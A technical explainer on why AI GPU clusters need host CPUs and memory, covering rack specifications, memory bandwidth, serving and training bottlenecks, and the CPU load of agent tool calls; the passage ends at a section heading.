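# Why growing GPU clusters need more CPUs and memory, and whether shortages could slow AI

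## The processors and memory in an AI cluster

An AI cluster is a set of computers that share a fast network and work together to train or run AI models. Most of the arithmetic happens on accelerators, which are chips built to do huge numbers of multiplications in parallel. Graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most common accelerators, and others include Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. Companies usually describe a cluster's size by its number of GPUs.

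NVIDIA, which designs the most widely used AI GPUs, also describes data centers by their GPU count. Its specification page describes a 100-megawatt data center as "40K NVIDIA Rubin GPUs". According to the page's figures, this design has one central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose processor found in any computer, for every two GPUs, so the data center also contains 20,000 CPUs. The GPUs have a total of 12 petabytes of memory, and the CPUs have up to 30 petabytes.

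CPUs and memory became hard to get in 2026. In *CPUs are Back*, an analysis for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, Wong and Patel (2026) wrote that leading AI labs were running out of CPUs and competing with cloud providers for ordinary servers. The Korean memory maker SK Hynix had reportedly sold its whole output for the year, according to *AI Has a Memory Problem*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS. Following one request through a cluster helps explain why GPU buyers need CPUs and memory too.

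### One request, from the network and back

When someone types a question into a chatbot, the text goes to a data center, where front-end computers check the account and pick a server to answer it. A server is a computer with its own processors, memory and network connections. In the Vera Rubin NVL72, NVIDIA's current rack-scale system, each server is a flat tray. *AI DLC Rack NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, a product page from the server maker GIGABYTE, lists two CPUs and four GPUs per tray. Eighteen trays and the switches that connect them fill a rack, a tall cabinet with shared power and cooling, so each rack has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. A cluster consists of many racks. One of NVIDIA's standard designs joins 14 of them, for 1,008 GPUs.

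The question enters the server through a network card, which has its own CPU. The BlueField-4 card in each tray contains a 64-core processor (a core is the unit that carries out a program's instructions) that handles encryption, storage traffic and security so that the main CPUs don't have to. The official count of 36 CPUs per rack excludes the 18 processors in these cards.

The host CPU comes next. It is the general-purpose processor in the same server as the accelerators. Its software splits the question into tokens, the word fragments that a language model works on, and groups it with other people's questions so that the GPU can process many at once. It then sends the GPU a stream of kernel launches, each an instruction to run one piece of work. NVIDIA's technical account of the platform describes this job as "keeping GPUs fed with data and commands". In the usual arrangement, a GPU sits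 idle when it receives no kernel launches.

The GPU now runs the model. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are already in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in the same package as the GPU. The GPU first processes the whole question, then generates the answer one token at a time, reading weights from HBM again for each new token. It also stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens, called the KV cache, so it doesn't have to process those tokens again. If the model is too large for one GPU, several GPUs each hold part of it and constantly exchange results. NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components*, a guide to the previous generation of racks, calls this "East/West" traffic. In those racks, it uses separate network hardware from the "North/South" traffic that links the rack to storage and the outside world. The finished tokens go back to the host CPU, which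 turns them into text and sends it over the network.

Two more kinds of memory support this process. Host memory is attached to the host CPU and holds the operating system, the serving software, data on its way to the GPU and, when HBM fills up, part of the KV cache. Solid-state drives (SSDs), which keep their contents without power, store a model's weights before it starts up and data the server may need again soon. Racks can also use shared storage elsewhere in the data center, and NVIDIA now sells a shared flash system specifically for KV caches.

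So far the request has needed only one server, but a model asked "what is wrong with this program?" may have to run the program to find out. That work normally goes to a CPU server, which has CPUs and no accelerators. CPU servers also run databases, web searches, storage and the management of the cluster; NVIDIA's guide assumes twelve management servers for a large installation. A CPU server may use the same chip that serves as a host. NVIDIA's *CPU for the Age of AI* describes the Vera CPU both as the companion of Rubin GPUs and in a rack of its own, with up to 256 CPUs and room for more than 22,500 separate software environments at a time. Each Vera has 88 cores, so that is about one environment per core.

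CPU servers can take up a lot of space and power. Wong and Patel identify a 48-megawatt building for CPUs and storage that supports a 295-megawatt GPU cluster at Fairwater, the Microsoft data centers built for OpenAI. A description of the GPU racks would not include those CPUs.

### How large and how fast each memory is

Both HBM and host memory are forms of DRAM, working memory that loses its contents without power. They differ mostly in how the chips connect to the processor. HBM is a stack of DRAM dies packaged beside the accelerator, with a very wide connection that can move a lot of data at once. Host memory in this system is LPDDR5X, a low-power DRAM also used in phones and laptops, and it sits on removable modules near the CPU.

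The important measures for each level of memory are capacity, which is how much it holds, and bandwidth, which is how much data the processor can move in or out per second. The values for the Vera Rubin NVL72 are as follows.

| Level | Per unit | Capacity per rack | Bandwidth per rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 288 GB at 19.2 TB/s per GPU | 20.7 TB | 1,400 TB/s |
| Host memory | up to 1.5 TB at up to 1.2 TB/s per CPU | up to 54 TB | about 43 TB/s |
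| Solid-state drives | four data drives per server | depends on the drives | about 2.3 TB/s at most |

The HBM figures and host memory capacity come from NVIDIA's specification page. The rack's host memory bandwidth is 36 times NVIDIA's figure for one CPU. The drive bandwidth is an upper limit based on GIGABYTE's server, whose four data drives use sixth-generation PCIe. With the usual four lanes per drive, each connection can carry about 32 GB/s in one direction, and actual drives will be somewhat slower. Buyers choose the size of the drives. For a server of the previous generation, Lenovo's *Technical specifications* allow up to eight 4 TB drives, or 576 TB in a rack of eighteen servers, around ten times the host memory in the table.

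NVIDIA lowered its HBM bandwidth figure during 2026, from 22 TB/s per GPU in a June datasheet, which marked it as preliminary, to 19.2 TB/s on the current page. That difference of about 13% is small compared with the gaps between the levels of memory. Per rack, HBM has less than half the capacity of host memory but about 32 times the bandwidth. The bandwidth gap was similar in the previous generation's GB300 NVL72, for which NVIDIA lists 576 TB/s for HBM and 14 TB/s for host memory.

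To see how the gap affects a user, suppose a model has 200 GB of weights on one GPU and uses all of them for every token.

- From HBM, at 19.2 TB/s, one reading of the weights takes about 10 milliseconds, so a single answer could grow by at most about 100 tokens per second.
- From host memory, the data must also cross the link between CPU and GPU. NVIDIA rates that link at 1.8 TB/s counting both directions, so about 0.9 TB/s one way. One reading takes about 220 milliseconds, and the answer grows by four or five tokens per second.
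- From the server's four drives, one reading takes more than a second and a half.

Real systems do better than this in total because one reading of the weights can serve many users' requests together. The levels still rank in the same order, which is why weights in active use belong in HBM and host memory holds what the GPU needs less often. The wait before the first byte arrives also grows with distance from the GPU. NVIDIA puts access times in nanoseconds for HBM and host memory, and in microseconds (thousands of nanoseconds) for local drives.

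Announcements sometimes combine different levels of memory into one total. The 14-rack design has 1,046 TB of what NVIDIA calls "fast memory", which is HBM plus host memory. Nearly three quarters of it is host memory.

### Four kinds of work

How much of each part a cluster needs depends on what it is running. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. This text exists before training begins, and according to Wong and Patel, the CPUs' main task is to store, divide and index it for the GPUs.

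In reinforcement learning, which comes later in training, the model attempts tasks, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests, and learns from its scores. For code and mathematics, running and scoring each attempt is largely CPU work.

In chatbot serving, the case described above, the model answers a question, with short CPU steps before and after the GPU's part. An agent runs the model in a loop, calling a tool, reading the result and deciding what to do next, perhaps dozens of times for one request. Its code often runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment on a CPU server, and the KV cache grows with every round. As reinforcement learning and agents have taken up more of the work, the number of CPUs operators want per GPU has been changing.

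### Two meanings of "bottleneck"

A bottleneck is the part of a system that limits the rate of the whole. If every request has to pass through several parts, and part *i* could handle *rᵢ* requests per second on its own, then the system can handle at most

```
throughput = min(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ)
```

With made-up numbers for a service that runs agents:

```
GPUs:                       100 requests per second
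Host CPUs:                   80 requests per second
Sandboxes on CPU servers:    60 requests per second
```

The service completes 60 requests per second, and the GPUs are busy 60% of the time. Doubling the number of GPUs leaves the rate at 60 and reduces their use to 30%. Adding a third more sandboxes raises the rate to 80. At that rate, the host CPUs also become a limit, so adding more sandboxes doesn't help without more host CPUs.

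The formula covers only the parts a request needs. A question that requires no tools doesn't use the sandboxes, so the same hardware could handle 80 such questions per second. The formula also assumes that the parts work on different requests at the same time. For a single request, the delays add up. If it takes one second on the GPU and three in a sandbox, the user waits four seconds, even if the GPU works on other requests during those three. A slow CPU step can therefore make users wait longer without leaving any GPU idle, as long as enough other requests are waiting and there is memory to hold them. Because requests arrive unevenly, real systems usually handle somewhat fewer per second than the formula gives.

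The bottleneck described so far occurs inside a running system and leaves paid-for GPUs idle. People in the industry also use "bottleneck" for a supply-chain shortage that keeps GPUs out of service or makes them more expensive to equip. The arithmetic is similar. Suppose a manufacturer has 7,200 Rubin GPUs, 3,600 Vera CPUs and 4,320 TB of host memory. It has enough GPUs and CPUs for 100 racks, but if each rack gets the full 54 TB, it has enough memory for only 80, and 1,440 GPUs stay in the warehouse.

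The manufacturer would probably still build all 100 racks. NVIDIA specifies "up to" 54 TB per rack, so the manufacturer could install about 43 TB in each, or pay more for memory that would otherwise have gone to another buyer. CSIS reports that in June 2026 American trade associations for telecoms, carmakers, medical-device makers and others asked the Trump administration to act on the shortage, arguing that demand from AI data centers was raising their costs. A supply shortage can therefore lead to fewer racks, more expensive racks or racks with less memory. Having less memory per rack may then create a bottleneck in the running system if the work needs the memory that the buyer left out.

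HBM leaves much less room for this sort of adjustment, because it is part of the accelerator and a GPU can't be finished without it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, a set of estimates from a research institute that tracks AI hardware, lists HBM as one of the three main constraints on AI chip production, along with advanced logic wafers (the silicon discs on which the processors are made) and the packaging that joins processor and memory. The estimates run to the end of 2025 and cover only the accelerator, so they don't show whether host CPUs and storage have also become a constraint.

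The two kinds of bottleneck also require different evidence. Idle GPUs in a measured system may mean that it has too few CPUs, but badly written software can also leave GPUs idle on a machine with plenty of CPUs. In neither case can we infer whether CPUs are hard to buy. Long queues and rising prices do show that CPUs are hard to buy, but we can't infer from them how many GPUs are idle as a result, since an operator who expects a shortage may order early, run other work in the meantime or make do with older servers. Wong and Patel's report that labs were scrambling for CPUs is evidence of the supply problem, but quantifying the lost GPU time would require measurements from inside the clusters.

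## What the host CPU does inside a GPU server

Researchers have made such measurements on single servers by taking CPU cores away and observing the effect on the GPUs. The most detailed ones for models that span several GPUs come from *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference* (2026), by Chung, Jia and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology. They tested vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models. vLLM splits the host's work among several processes, which are programs that run side by side. One process receives requests and tokenizes their text, another schedules the work, and each GPU has its own process that launches its kernels. A server with eight GPUs therefore runs ten processes and needs at least ten cores to give each process its own.

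### From text to kernel launches

A language model works on numbers, so the host has to replace each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Byte pair encoding, a common method, starts from single characters or bytes and merges neighboring pieces in a set order until no listed pair remains. Tokenization time grows in proportion to the length of the text, so a short question takes almost no time. But an agent resends its whole history at every turn, with perhaps a few hundred new tokens from the latest tool's output at the end. The KV cache lets the GPU skip the old part, but vLLM has to tokenize all the text before it can look for a match in the cache.

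Chung and colleagues measured the effect with cached contexts of up to about 100,000 tokens, adding 256 new tokens per request. With long contexts and large batches, tokenization accounted for up to about 80% of the time to first token, the delay between sending a request and receiving the first token of the answer. The share was this high partly because the GPU had only 256 new tokens to process per request, while the tokenizer's work grew with the length of the context. When a user first submits a long document, the GPU has to process all of it, so tokenization is a much smaller part of the wait.

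The scheduler then adds the request to a batch. Because answers differ in length, it revises the batch after every token or every few tokens, adding new requests as old ones finish. According to *Blink* (Siavashi, Scazzariello and colleagues, 2026), control returns after each step to the CPU, which updates the list of requests, assigns memory for the KV cache and starts the next step. An answer of 500 tokens can go through this loop about 500 times.

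Each step consists of many kernels, such as a matrix multiplication or a normalization. In the default mode of PyTorch, the most common software framework for language models, a single CPU thread launches them one after another. *TaxBreak* (Vellaisamy, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) timed this process on servers using one H100 or H200 GPU. Even an empty kernel started about 4.5 to 4.7 microseconds after the CPU's launch call. The software that prepares each launch adds to this time, and for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the host spent about 13.7 microseconds per kernel in total.

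The number of kernels launched per token depends heavily on the kind of model. Llama-3.2-1B, which uses all its weights for every token, needed about 850 launches per token. OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, needed about 9,300. At 4.7 microseconds each, OLMoE's launches take 44 milliseconds per token, which limits it to about 23 tokens per second even if the GPU's own work takes no time. The GPU was busy for only 15.5% of the OLMoE test.

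The CPU can launch a kernel before the GPU has finished the previous one, so the GPU loses no time as long as there are kernels in the queue. Larger batches help because each kernel runs longer while the number of launches stays about the same. The batch size needed to keep the GPU busy depends on the server. *Characterizing and Optimizing LLM Inference Workloads on CPU-GPU Coupled Architectures* (Vellaisamy, Turner and colleagues, 2025) found that NVIDIA's GH200, which joins a GPU to an Arm-based Grace CPU, remained limited by its CPU at batches up to four times as large as on servers with conventional hosts. At large batches, it processed prompts for Llama-3.2-1B 1.9 to 2.7 times faster than the other servers. The paper attributes the GH200's weakness at small batches to the speed of a single Grace core. It did not test Vera, the generation after Grace.

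A host therefore needs fast cores for some of its work and many cores for the rest. A single thread does the launching, so extra cores don't speed it up. In *TaxBreak*, Vellaisamy and colleagues compared two servers with GPUs of the same generation and found that the one with the faster CPU spent 10% to 29% less time on host work. For models limited by the host, that server finished the whole computation in up to 14% less time, even though its GPU ran at a lower clock speed. Tokenization, however, spreads over many threads, and the separate processes also need cores to run on. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a hardware paper by the Chinese lab DeepSeek about one of its models, recommends base clock speeds above 4 GHz and enough cores per GPU to avoid bottlenecks. DeepSeek doesn't sell CPUs, so it has no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate the need for them.

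### How faster GPUs raise the host's share

A simple ratio describes the balance between the two processors:

```
host share = host time / (host time + GPU time)
```

*TaxBreak* reports the GPU's share rather than the host's. For GPT-2 with a batch of 16, the host worked for 5.52 milliseconds and the GPU for 15.43, so the host's share was 26%. If a new GPU did the same work in a third of the time with the same host, it would need 5.14 milliseconds, and the host's share would rise to 52%.

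The speedup from a faster GPU depends on how much the host's work overlaps with the GPU's. If they take turns, a GPU three times as fast cuts the total time from 20.95 to 10.66 milliseconds, making the system about twice as fast. If they overlap perfectly, the total time is that of the slower one. It falls from 15.43 to 5.52 milliseconds, a gain of 2.8 times, but an even faster GPU would not reduce it further because the host is then the slower one. Real systems fall between these two cases.

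The result depends heavily on the starting point. The table applies the same calculation to two more workloads from *TaxBreak*, both with 2,048-token prompts in batches of four.

| Workload | Host share as measured | Host share with a GPU three times faster | Gain in speed without overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, prompts | 7% | 18% | 2.6 times |
| GPT-2, batch of 16 | 26% | 52% | 2.0 times |
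| Qwen1.5-MoE, prompts | 76% | 90% | 1.2 times |

Vellaisamy and colleagues measured a similar case when they switched Llama-3.2-1B to FlashAttention-2, software that greatly reduces the GPU's work on long texts. With a batch of eight, the total time fell from 303.9 to 95.5 milliseconds. The host's work also fell, from 11.7 to 8.9 milliseconds, but its share of the total rose from 4% to 10%. The host's share can therefore rise even when the system gets much faster, so a rise is a reason to look at the CPU next but doesn't prove there is a problem.

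These percentages come from small models on one GPU, mostly in PyTorch's default mode. In a model with hundreds of billions of weights, each kernel takes much longer to run, so the host has more time to queue the next one before the GPU runs out of work. But such a model doesn't fit on one GPU, and splitting it across several brings back part of the problem.

### One late process, many waiting GPUs

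GPUs that share a model exchange their results in collective operations. In an all-reduce, for example, the GPUs add up their partial results and each receives the sum. No GPU can finish until all have joined. If the operating system takes a CPU core away for a millisecond from the process that launches one GPU's work, that GPU joins a millisecond late, and in a group of eight the other seven wait.

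Adding GPUs makes this worse for two reasons. Each GPU has a smaller part of the model to compute, so its time per step falls while the host's does not, as in the formula above. There are also more processes that can be late. If each process has a probability *p* of a delay in a given step, and the delays are independent, the chance that at least one of *N* processes holds up the group is

```
1 − (1 − p)^N
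```

If *p* is 1%, the chance of at least one delay is 1% for one GPU, 8% for eight and 52% for 72. These numbers only illustrate the trend because, in practice, delays are often related, since processes in one server compete for the same cores.

Python programs pause now and then to reclaim unused memory, and they can't launch new kernels during these pauses, which can last hundreds of milliseconds. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports the effect on a training cluster at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Different processes paused at different times, and each pause held up the whole job. On a job with 128 parallel copies of the model, engineers made every process pause together once every 500 training steps, which improved performance by 12.6% without adding CPUs.

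### The Georgia Tech experiments

Chung and colleagues studied this kind of delay in controlled experiments. They served Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3 30B on four and on eight H100 GPUs. For each combination of model and GPU count, they tried five CPU core counts: one more than the number of GPUs, two more, and two, four and eight cores per GPU. With eight GPUs, the counts ranged from 9 to 64 cores.

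The researchers kept the server busy with background requests of up to 114,000 tokens. Most of their text was cached, as it would be for agents. They sent 8 or 16 requests per second to the Llama models and 2 or 4 to Qwen, which timed out at every core count at the higher rates. They added uncached test requests of 2,800 tokens to this traffic and measured how long each took to return its first token.

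When the background requests were long, the wait was 1.47 to 7.11 times shorter with ample cores than with the fewest. Some of the servers with too few cores did not answer within the 200-second limit. According to the group, these servers were in a feedback loop in which tokenization filled the CPU and delayed scheduling and kernel launches, so requests stayed in the system longer while new ones arrived and added more tokenization. In another test, on four newer Blackwell GPUs, going from 5 cores to 32 cut the wait more than fivefold.

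To find where the time went, the group profiled individual kernels for Llama 3.1 8B on four GPUs. The compute kernels took almost the same time with 6 CPU cores as with 32, differing by less than 1%, but the collective operations took 3.47 times as long with 6 cores. The slowest 1% of these operations lasted at least 1.3 seconds on one GPU and 5.1 to 6.2 seconds on the others, which were waiting for it. So the GPUs calculated at full speed whenever they had work, and lost time only by waiting. An operator could easily miss this, because NVIDIA's standard monitoring tool counts a GPU as busy while it waits inside a collective operation.

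The group found another delay on the CPU side. At every step, vLLM's scheduler sends instructions to the GPU processes through shared memory, and it can't write the next message until every process has read the last one. Both sides check the memory continuously, which uses up CPU cores that are already in short supply. Under load, the slowest 1% of these host-side delays came to between 0.54 and 1.70 seconds per step, more than 90% of it in the processes that receive the message. Ample cores cut the delay roughly in half but could not remove it, because each message still has to wait for the slowest process. SGLang and TensorRT-LLM, two other major serving programs, have the same dependence in their code, though the group did not measure the resulting delay.

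### How often servers run this short of cores

The 7.11-fold improvement is relative to a very poor baseline of nine cores for ten processes, where two processes must always share a core. With one core per process, which is a fairer baseline, the wait was still 2.63 times longer on average than with ample cores, because the tokenizer alone starts more threads than the remaining cores can run. Each background request produced only one token of output, so the experiment measures how long users wait for an answer to begin and doesn't measure the loss in total output for an ordinary mix of requests.

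Siavashi and colleagues measured the output of a single H100 running Llama-3 8B on vLLM while a file-compression program ran on the same CPU. In the heaviest setting, the average time to first token rose from 74 milliseconds to 16.6 seconds, while the time for each later token rose only from 13.0 to 14.8 milliseconds. Total output fell from 7,475 to 1,961 tokens per second. An overloaded CPU can thus waste most of a GPU's capacity, but the researchers deliberately loaded this server with unrelated work.

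Operators who use whole servers are rarely this short of CPU cores. The Georgia Tech machines have 64 cores for eight GPUs, so the "ample" setting is the complete server. Amazon's cloud instance with eight H100s has up to 24 virtual cores per GPU, or about 12 physical cores, since a virtual core is usually half of a physical one. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin racks, described above, have 44 cores per GPU. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that CPU scarcity is rare for large jobs that fill a server.

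Users of two shared university clusters often requested few CPU cores for their GPUs, according to 4.65 million job allocation records from 2024. The clusters have several hundred GPUs between them. On the teaching cluster, users choose their own number of cores, and the default is one per task. H100 servers accounted for 34,300 of that cluster's 50,900 GPU-hours, and some of their users requested a single core for four or eight GPUs. The research cluster gives each GPU a proportional share of the server's cores unless the user overrides it. Very low allocations were less common there, but many jobs still had fewer than eight cores per GPU. The clusters also run chemistry and fluid-dynamics programs, and the records don't include job speeds, so we can't tell from them how much GPU time was lost.

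CPU cores are cheap compared with GPUs. The group puts the price of a virtual core at 3 to 6 cents per hour and that of Amazon's eight-H100 instance at $55.04 per hour. At 5 cents each, 16 more virtual cores add 80 cents an hour, or about 1.5%. Getting the whole improvement in the experiment costs more, because going from 9 physical cores to 64 takes about 110 more virtual cores. At the same price, those add $5.50 an hour, or 10% of the instance's price. If the cores are available, that is still a small price for a wait several times shorter.

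### Loading data for training

In training, the host also has to supply the data. While the GPU works on one batch, the CPU reads the next from storage, decodes it and converts it into arrays of numbers. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DataHelix*, state the condition for doing this without loss:

```
preparation time of batch t+1 + delivery time of batch t+1 ≤ GPU time of batch t
```

If the left side is larger, the GPU waits for the difference, in what engineers call a data stall.

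Data stalls were a well-known problem before large language models became dominant. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Data Stalls in DNN Training*, Mohan, Phanishayee and colleagues (2020) studied nine image and audio models on servers from a Microsoft cluster. Depending on the model, preprocessing required 3 to 24 CPU cores per GPU, but the servers had only three per GPU. In the worst cases, preprocessing took up 65% of the training time. Faster GPUs made the problem more visible. With three cores per GPU and an optimized loading program, a small image model had no preprocessing stalls on an older GPU but lost half its training time to them on a newer one.

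The same researchers tested two language models and found no stalls. Image training decodes and randomly crops every picture again on each pass through the data, but a developer can process text once and reuse the result. The large core counts in this older literature are therefore a poor guide to how many cores text pretraining needs.

Lin and colleagues analyzed 3,079 pretraining jobs at ByteDance from early 2024, each on at least 128 GPUs. Their records left out CPU operations such as data loading, so their reconstruction of each job's timing assumed that the GPUs never waited for that work. The reconstructed time per step differed from the real time by a median of 1.3%, and by at most 5.5% for nine jobs in ten. The researchers attribute most of this difference to GPUs waiting for CPU work. Slow workers made 42.5% of the jobs run at least 10% slower, but the common causes were mostly an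 uneven division of the model, or of long and short texts, among the GPUs, with memory pauses in Python the main exception.

Models that learn from images, video and sound have brought data stalls back. *MegaScale-Data* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2025), another ByteDance paper, reports that preparing audio takes 300 times as much computation per token as tokenizing text, and four times as much as decoding images. Developers could decode everything in advance, but the decoded files would take up far more storage. In one training step of a vision-language model on eight accelerators, Li and colleagues saw one process wait 61 seconds for its data while another spent 60 seconds waiting to synchronize. They chose that step as an illustration, and most steps took under 23 seconds.

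Better software removes much of this delay. The *DataHelix* system estimates how long each sample will take to prepare and sends it to a worker that can deliver it in time. It averaged 2.72 times the throughput of ordinary data loaders across 11 workloads on a single server. Google and Meta have moved the loading to CPU servers, which relieves the host but creates demand for CPUs elsewhere in the data center. Zhao and colleagues assign the loading to specialized processes so that the same batch isn't prepared separately for each GPU working on it. They report up to 4.5 times the training throughput in tests on as many as 4,096 GPUs.

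### Taking the host off the critical path

For serving, the most widely used remedy is CUDA Graphs, an NVIDIA feature that records a sequence of kernels and replays it with one launch. This removes most of the launch overhead for work that repeats exactly, but preparation can be slow. In their 2025 study, Vellaisamy and colleagues tried PyTorch's compiler, which can use these graphs, on the small model Gemma-2B. The compiler's most thorough setting took more than six minutes to prepare and produced the first token 1.3 times faster. Changing the batch size required a new compilation. The host also still has to choose the batch and start the graph at every step. vLLM had CUDA Graphs on in all the Georgia Tech serving tests, so the slowdowns in those tests occurred even with this remedy.

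vLLM and SGLang can also prepare the next step on the CPU while the GPU works on the current one. This hides the host's work as long as it takes less time than the GPU's. Siavashi and colleagues found that competition for the CPU breaks the arrangement, with the gaps between kernels growing from about 1 microsecond to 40. Reserving six cores for vLLM was the most effective of the standard countermeasures they tried. In a test with realistic traffic, output was still 16% lower than without the competing program, because programs on separate cores share parts of the CPU such as its cache. Most operators avoid the problem by giving a model the whole server. The cost is that spare host cores sit idle and can't take over work from CPU servers.

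Faster tokenizers let a server handle more requests. Chung and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 70B on four GPUs with five CPU cores, and the server timed out at 16 background requests per second. After they installed a faster tokenizer called fastokens, the server could handle that rate, though the wait for the first token was still 2.13 times longer than with ample cores. At 28 requests per second, the server timed out again.

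Blink, a more radical design by Siavashi and colleagues, moves control of serving from the host CPU to the GPU. One kernel runs permanently on the GPU and handles scheduling, batching and the KV cache, while a programmable network card receives requests and writes them directly into GPU memory. Even when no other programs competed for the host CPU, Blink generated up to 2.1 times as many tokens per second as established serving programs, and its output stayed stable when they did. However, the network card has its own processor, so part of the work has only moved there. Adopting this design would also mean rebuilding serving software, and vLLM and PyTorch still rely on the host for coordination. The tools that agents call would still need CPUs.

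## Why AI agents need CPUs beyond the GPU server

Most tools that AI agents call are ordinary programs that run on CPUs, such as compilers, databases and search programs. Software called the harness connects these tools to the model. It sends the model a prompt, reads the reply, starts the tool named in the reply and adds the tool's output to the next prompt. It repeats these steps until the model gives its final answer.

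### One coding task, step by step

Suppose a user asks a coding agent why an online shop rejects some valid delivery dates. The agent might take the steps below. The harness normally calls the model again between one tool and the next.

| Step | What happens | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The harness puts together the instructions, the request and earlier results | CPU |
| Model call | The model reads the prompt and writes a reply | GPU, with the host CPU launching its kernels |
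| Tool choice | The reply names a tool, and the harness checks that the agent may use it | GPU for the reply, CPU for the check |
| Code search | A program looks for the date function in the shop's files | CPU and disk |
| Database query | A database returns the rejected orders | CPU server |
| Web search | The harness asks an outside service for documentation and waits | The service's own computers |
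| Code execution | The sandbox runs the corrected function | CPU |
| Tests | The sandbox runs the shop's tests, perhaps several at once | CPU, often several cores |
| Next model call | The model reads the longer prompt | GPU, after the host CPU has tokenized the whole text again |

*Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) divides the work the same way, with the GPU running model inference and the CPU handling routing, retrieval, prompt construction, tools and checks. Real tasks can also branch or run several parts in parallel, according to *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026).

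Some tools could run on a GPU, such as a program that finds similar passages in a collection of texts. But the GPU first has to load the tool's model into its memory. Loading took so long that almost every tool measured in *Agentic CPU-GPU Scheduling for Heterogeneous AI Workloads* (2026) finished sooner on the CPU if the agent called it only once.

A task can go through the loop many times. *SAGA* (2026) says a task usually takes 10 to 100 model calls. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (2026) covers a commercial platform with more than 10,000 GPUs. A two-week sample from the platform had 11.69 million model requests in 1.42 million tasks, or about eight per task. When the harness continued without input from the user, the median time between the starts of consecutive requests was 8.3 seconds, and one interval in ten was longer than 51 seconds.

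### How much time agents spend in tools

*A CPU-Centric Perspective on Agentic AI* (Raj, Wang and Krishna, 2025) timed five agent systems on a server with a 48-core Intel CPU and an NVIDIA B200 GPU. Wang works at Intel, which sells server CPUs, and Raj did the research during an internship there. The table gives the results from the paper's first version.

| System | What it does | Time in tools | Where the tools do their work |
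|---|---|---|---|
| Haystack | Answers questions from 305 GB of web text | 84.5% to 90.6% of the total | Local CPU |
| Toolformer | Solves math problems with the online calculator WolframAlpha | 1.4 to 1.7 seconds | Outside service |
| ChemCrow | Answers chemistry questions from research papers | 4.0 to 10.1 seconds | Mostly outside services |
| LangChain | Searches the web and summarizes pages before answering | Up to 4.2 seconds searching and 3.5 summarizing | Outside service for the search, local CPU for the summary |
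| SWE-Agent | Writes and runs code | 43.8% to 78.7% of the total | Local CPU |

The often quoted maximum of 90.6% comes from Haystack, which spent 6 to 8 seconds searching its texts and less than half a second running the model. Haystack used exact search, which compares the question with every text in the collection. The researchers chose it because an earlier study had found that approximate search, which skips most of the comparisons, led to less accurate answers. An operator who accepted less accurate answers would need less CPU time, and a larger model would take up more of the total time. In an April 2026 revision of their paper, the researchers put the maximum at just under 90%.

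The revised version compares two main hardware systems, one of which combines NVIDIA's Grace CPU with an H200 GPU. The model took about 88% of Toolformer's time on the slower system and 77% on the faster one. If the calculator took equally long on both, the model ran about 2.2 times as fast on the faster system, but the whole task ran only 1.9 times as fast. Tools therefore take a larger share of the time as GPUs improve, just as the host CPU's work does inside the GPU server.

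Toolformer remains GPU-bound at 77%. Its calculator calls can run in parallel with almost no delay, but the KV cache grows with each added task, so running more tasks at once brings smaller gains. More CPUs would help it little. SWE-Agent spent most of its time running code in two of its three coding tests, but in the third the model took more than half the time.

Raj and colleagues also measured dynamic energy, which is the energy a processor uses beyond its idle consumption. With LangChain, the CPU's share rose from 20% for a single task to 44% for 128 simultaneous tasks. In the revised version of the paper, the CPU's share was 61% for Haystack and 11% to 18% for Toolformer. These percentages leave out idle power, so they are not shares of total electricity use. In the first version's test, idle power was 113 watts for the CPU system and 115 watts for the GPU.

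In more recent measurements with a larger model, tools took a smaller share of the time. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-source agent harnesses with a 35-billion-parameter model on one H100. Tools took 13% to 48% of the total time, depending on the harness and the kind of task, and the harness itself took up to 9%. The research team includes employees of AMD, which sells server CPUs, and of the cloud providers AWS and Microsoft.

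### Tool calls that mostly wait

A tool can take a long time without using much CPU. When Raj and colleagues increased the number of simultaneous LangChain tasks from 64 to 128, on a CPU that can run 96 threads, the average time to produce a summary rose from 2.9 to 6.3 seconds. Fetching web pages hardly slowed down, because a program that is waiting for another computer leaves the CPU free. Raj and colleagues count these waits as tool processing on CPUs, so the shares of latency they attribute to CPUs overstate how much CPU capacity agents need.

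In *Not All AI Agents Are Equal*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) measured waiting and local work separately. They tested three kinds of agent on a cloud machine with 24 virtual cores, using Gemini 3 Flash as the remote model. They recorded the model's replies once and replayed them to keep the tool calls the same in every run.

| Kind of agent | Local tools' share of total time | Average CPU use, apparently as a share of one core | Speedup from 2 to 8 cores |
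|---|---|---|---|
| Answering from a local text collection | 62% | 86% | 13 times |
| Coding | 39% | 22% | 1.9 times |
| Web search | 10.5% | 14% | 1.04 times |

The speedups come from one benchmark of each kind, with a new request arriving every two seconds. Web search agents spent about half their time waiting for outside services, so six more cores made almost no difference. The searches themselves need CPUs too, but those are in the search company's data centers, so the agent's operator doesn't have to buy them.

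Local tools don't keep a core busy all the time either. In *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency*, Adiletta, Ji and colleagues (2026) replayed 39 command-line tasks on a desktop processor, excluding time spent on the model. Raising the clock speed from 2.5 to 5.5 GHz shortened the median task by only about 15%. If part of a task's time shrinks in proportion to clock speed and the rest is fixed, the part that shrinks is roughly a quarter of the total at 2.5 GHz. Giving one agent four cores instead of one made it only 3% to 5% faster. An operator therefore needs many cores mainly to run many agents at once.

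### Idle on average, short at times

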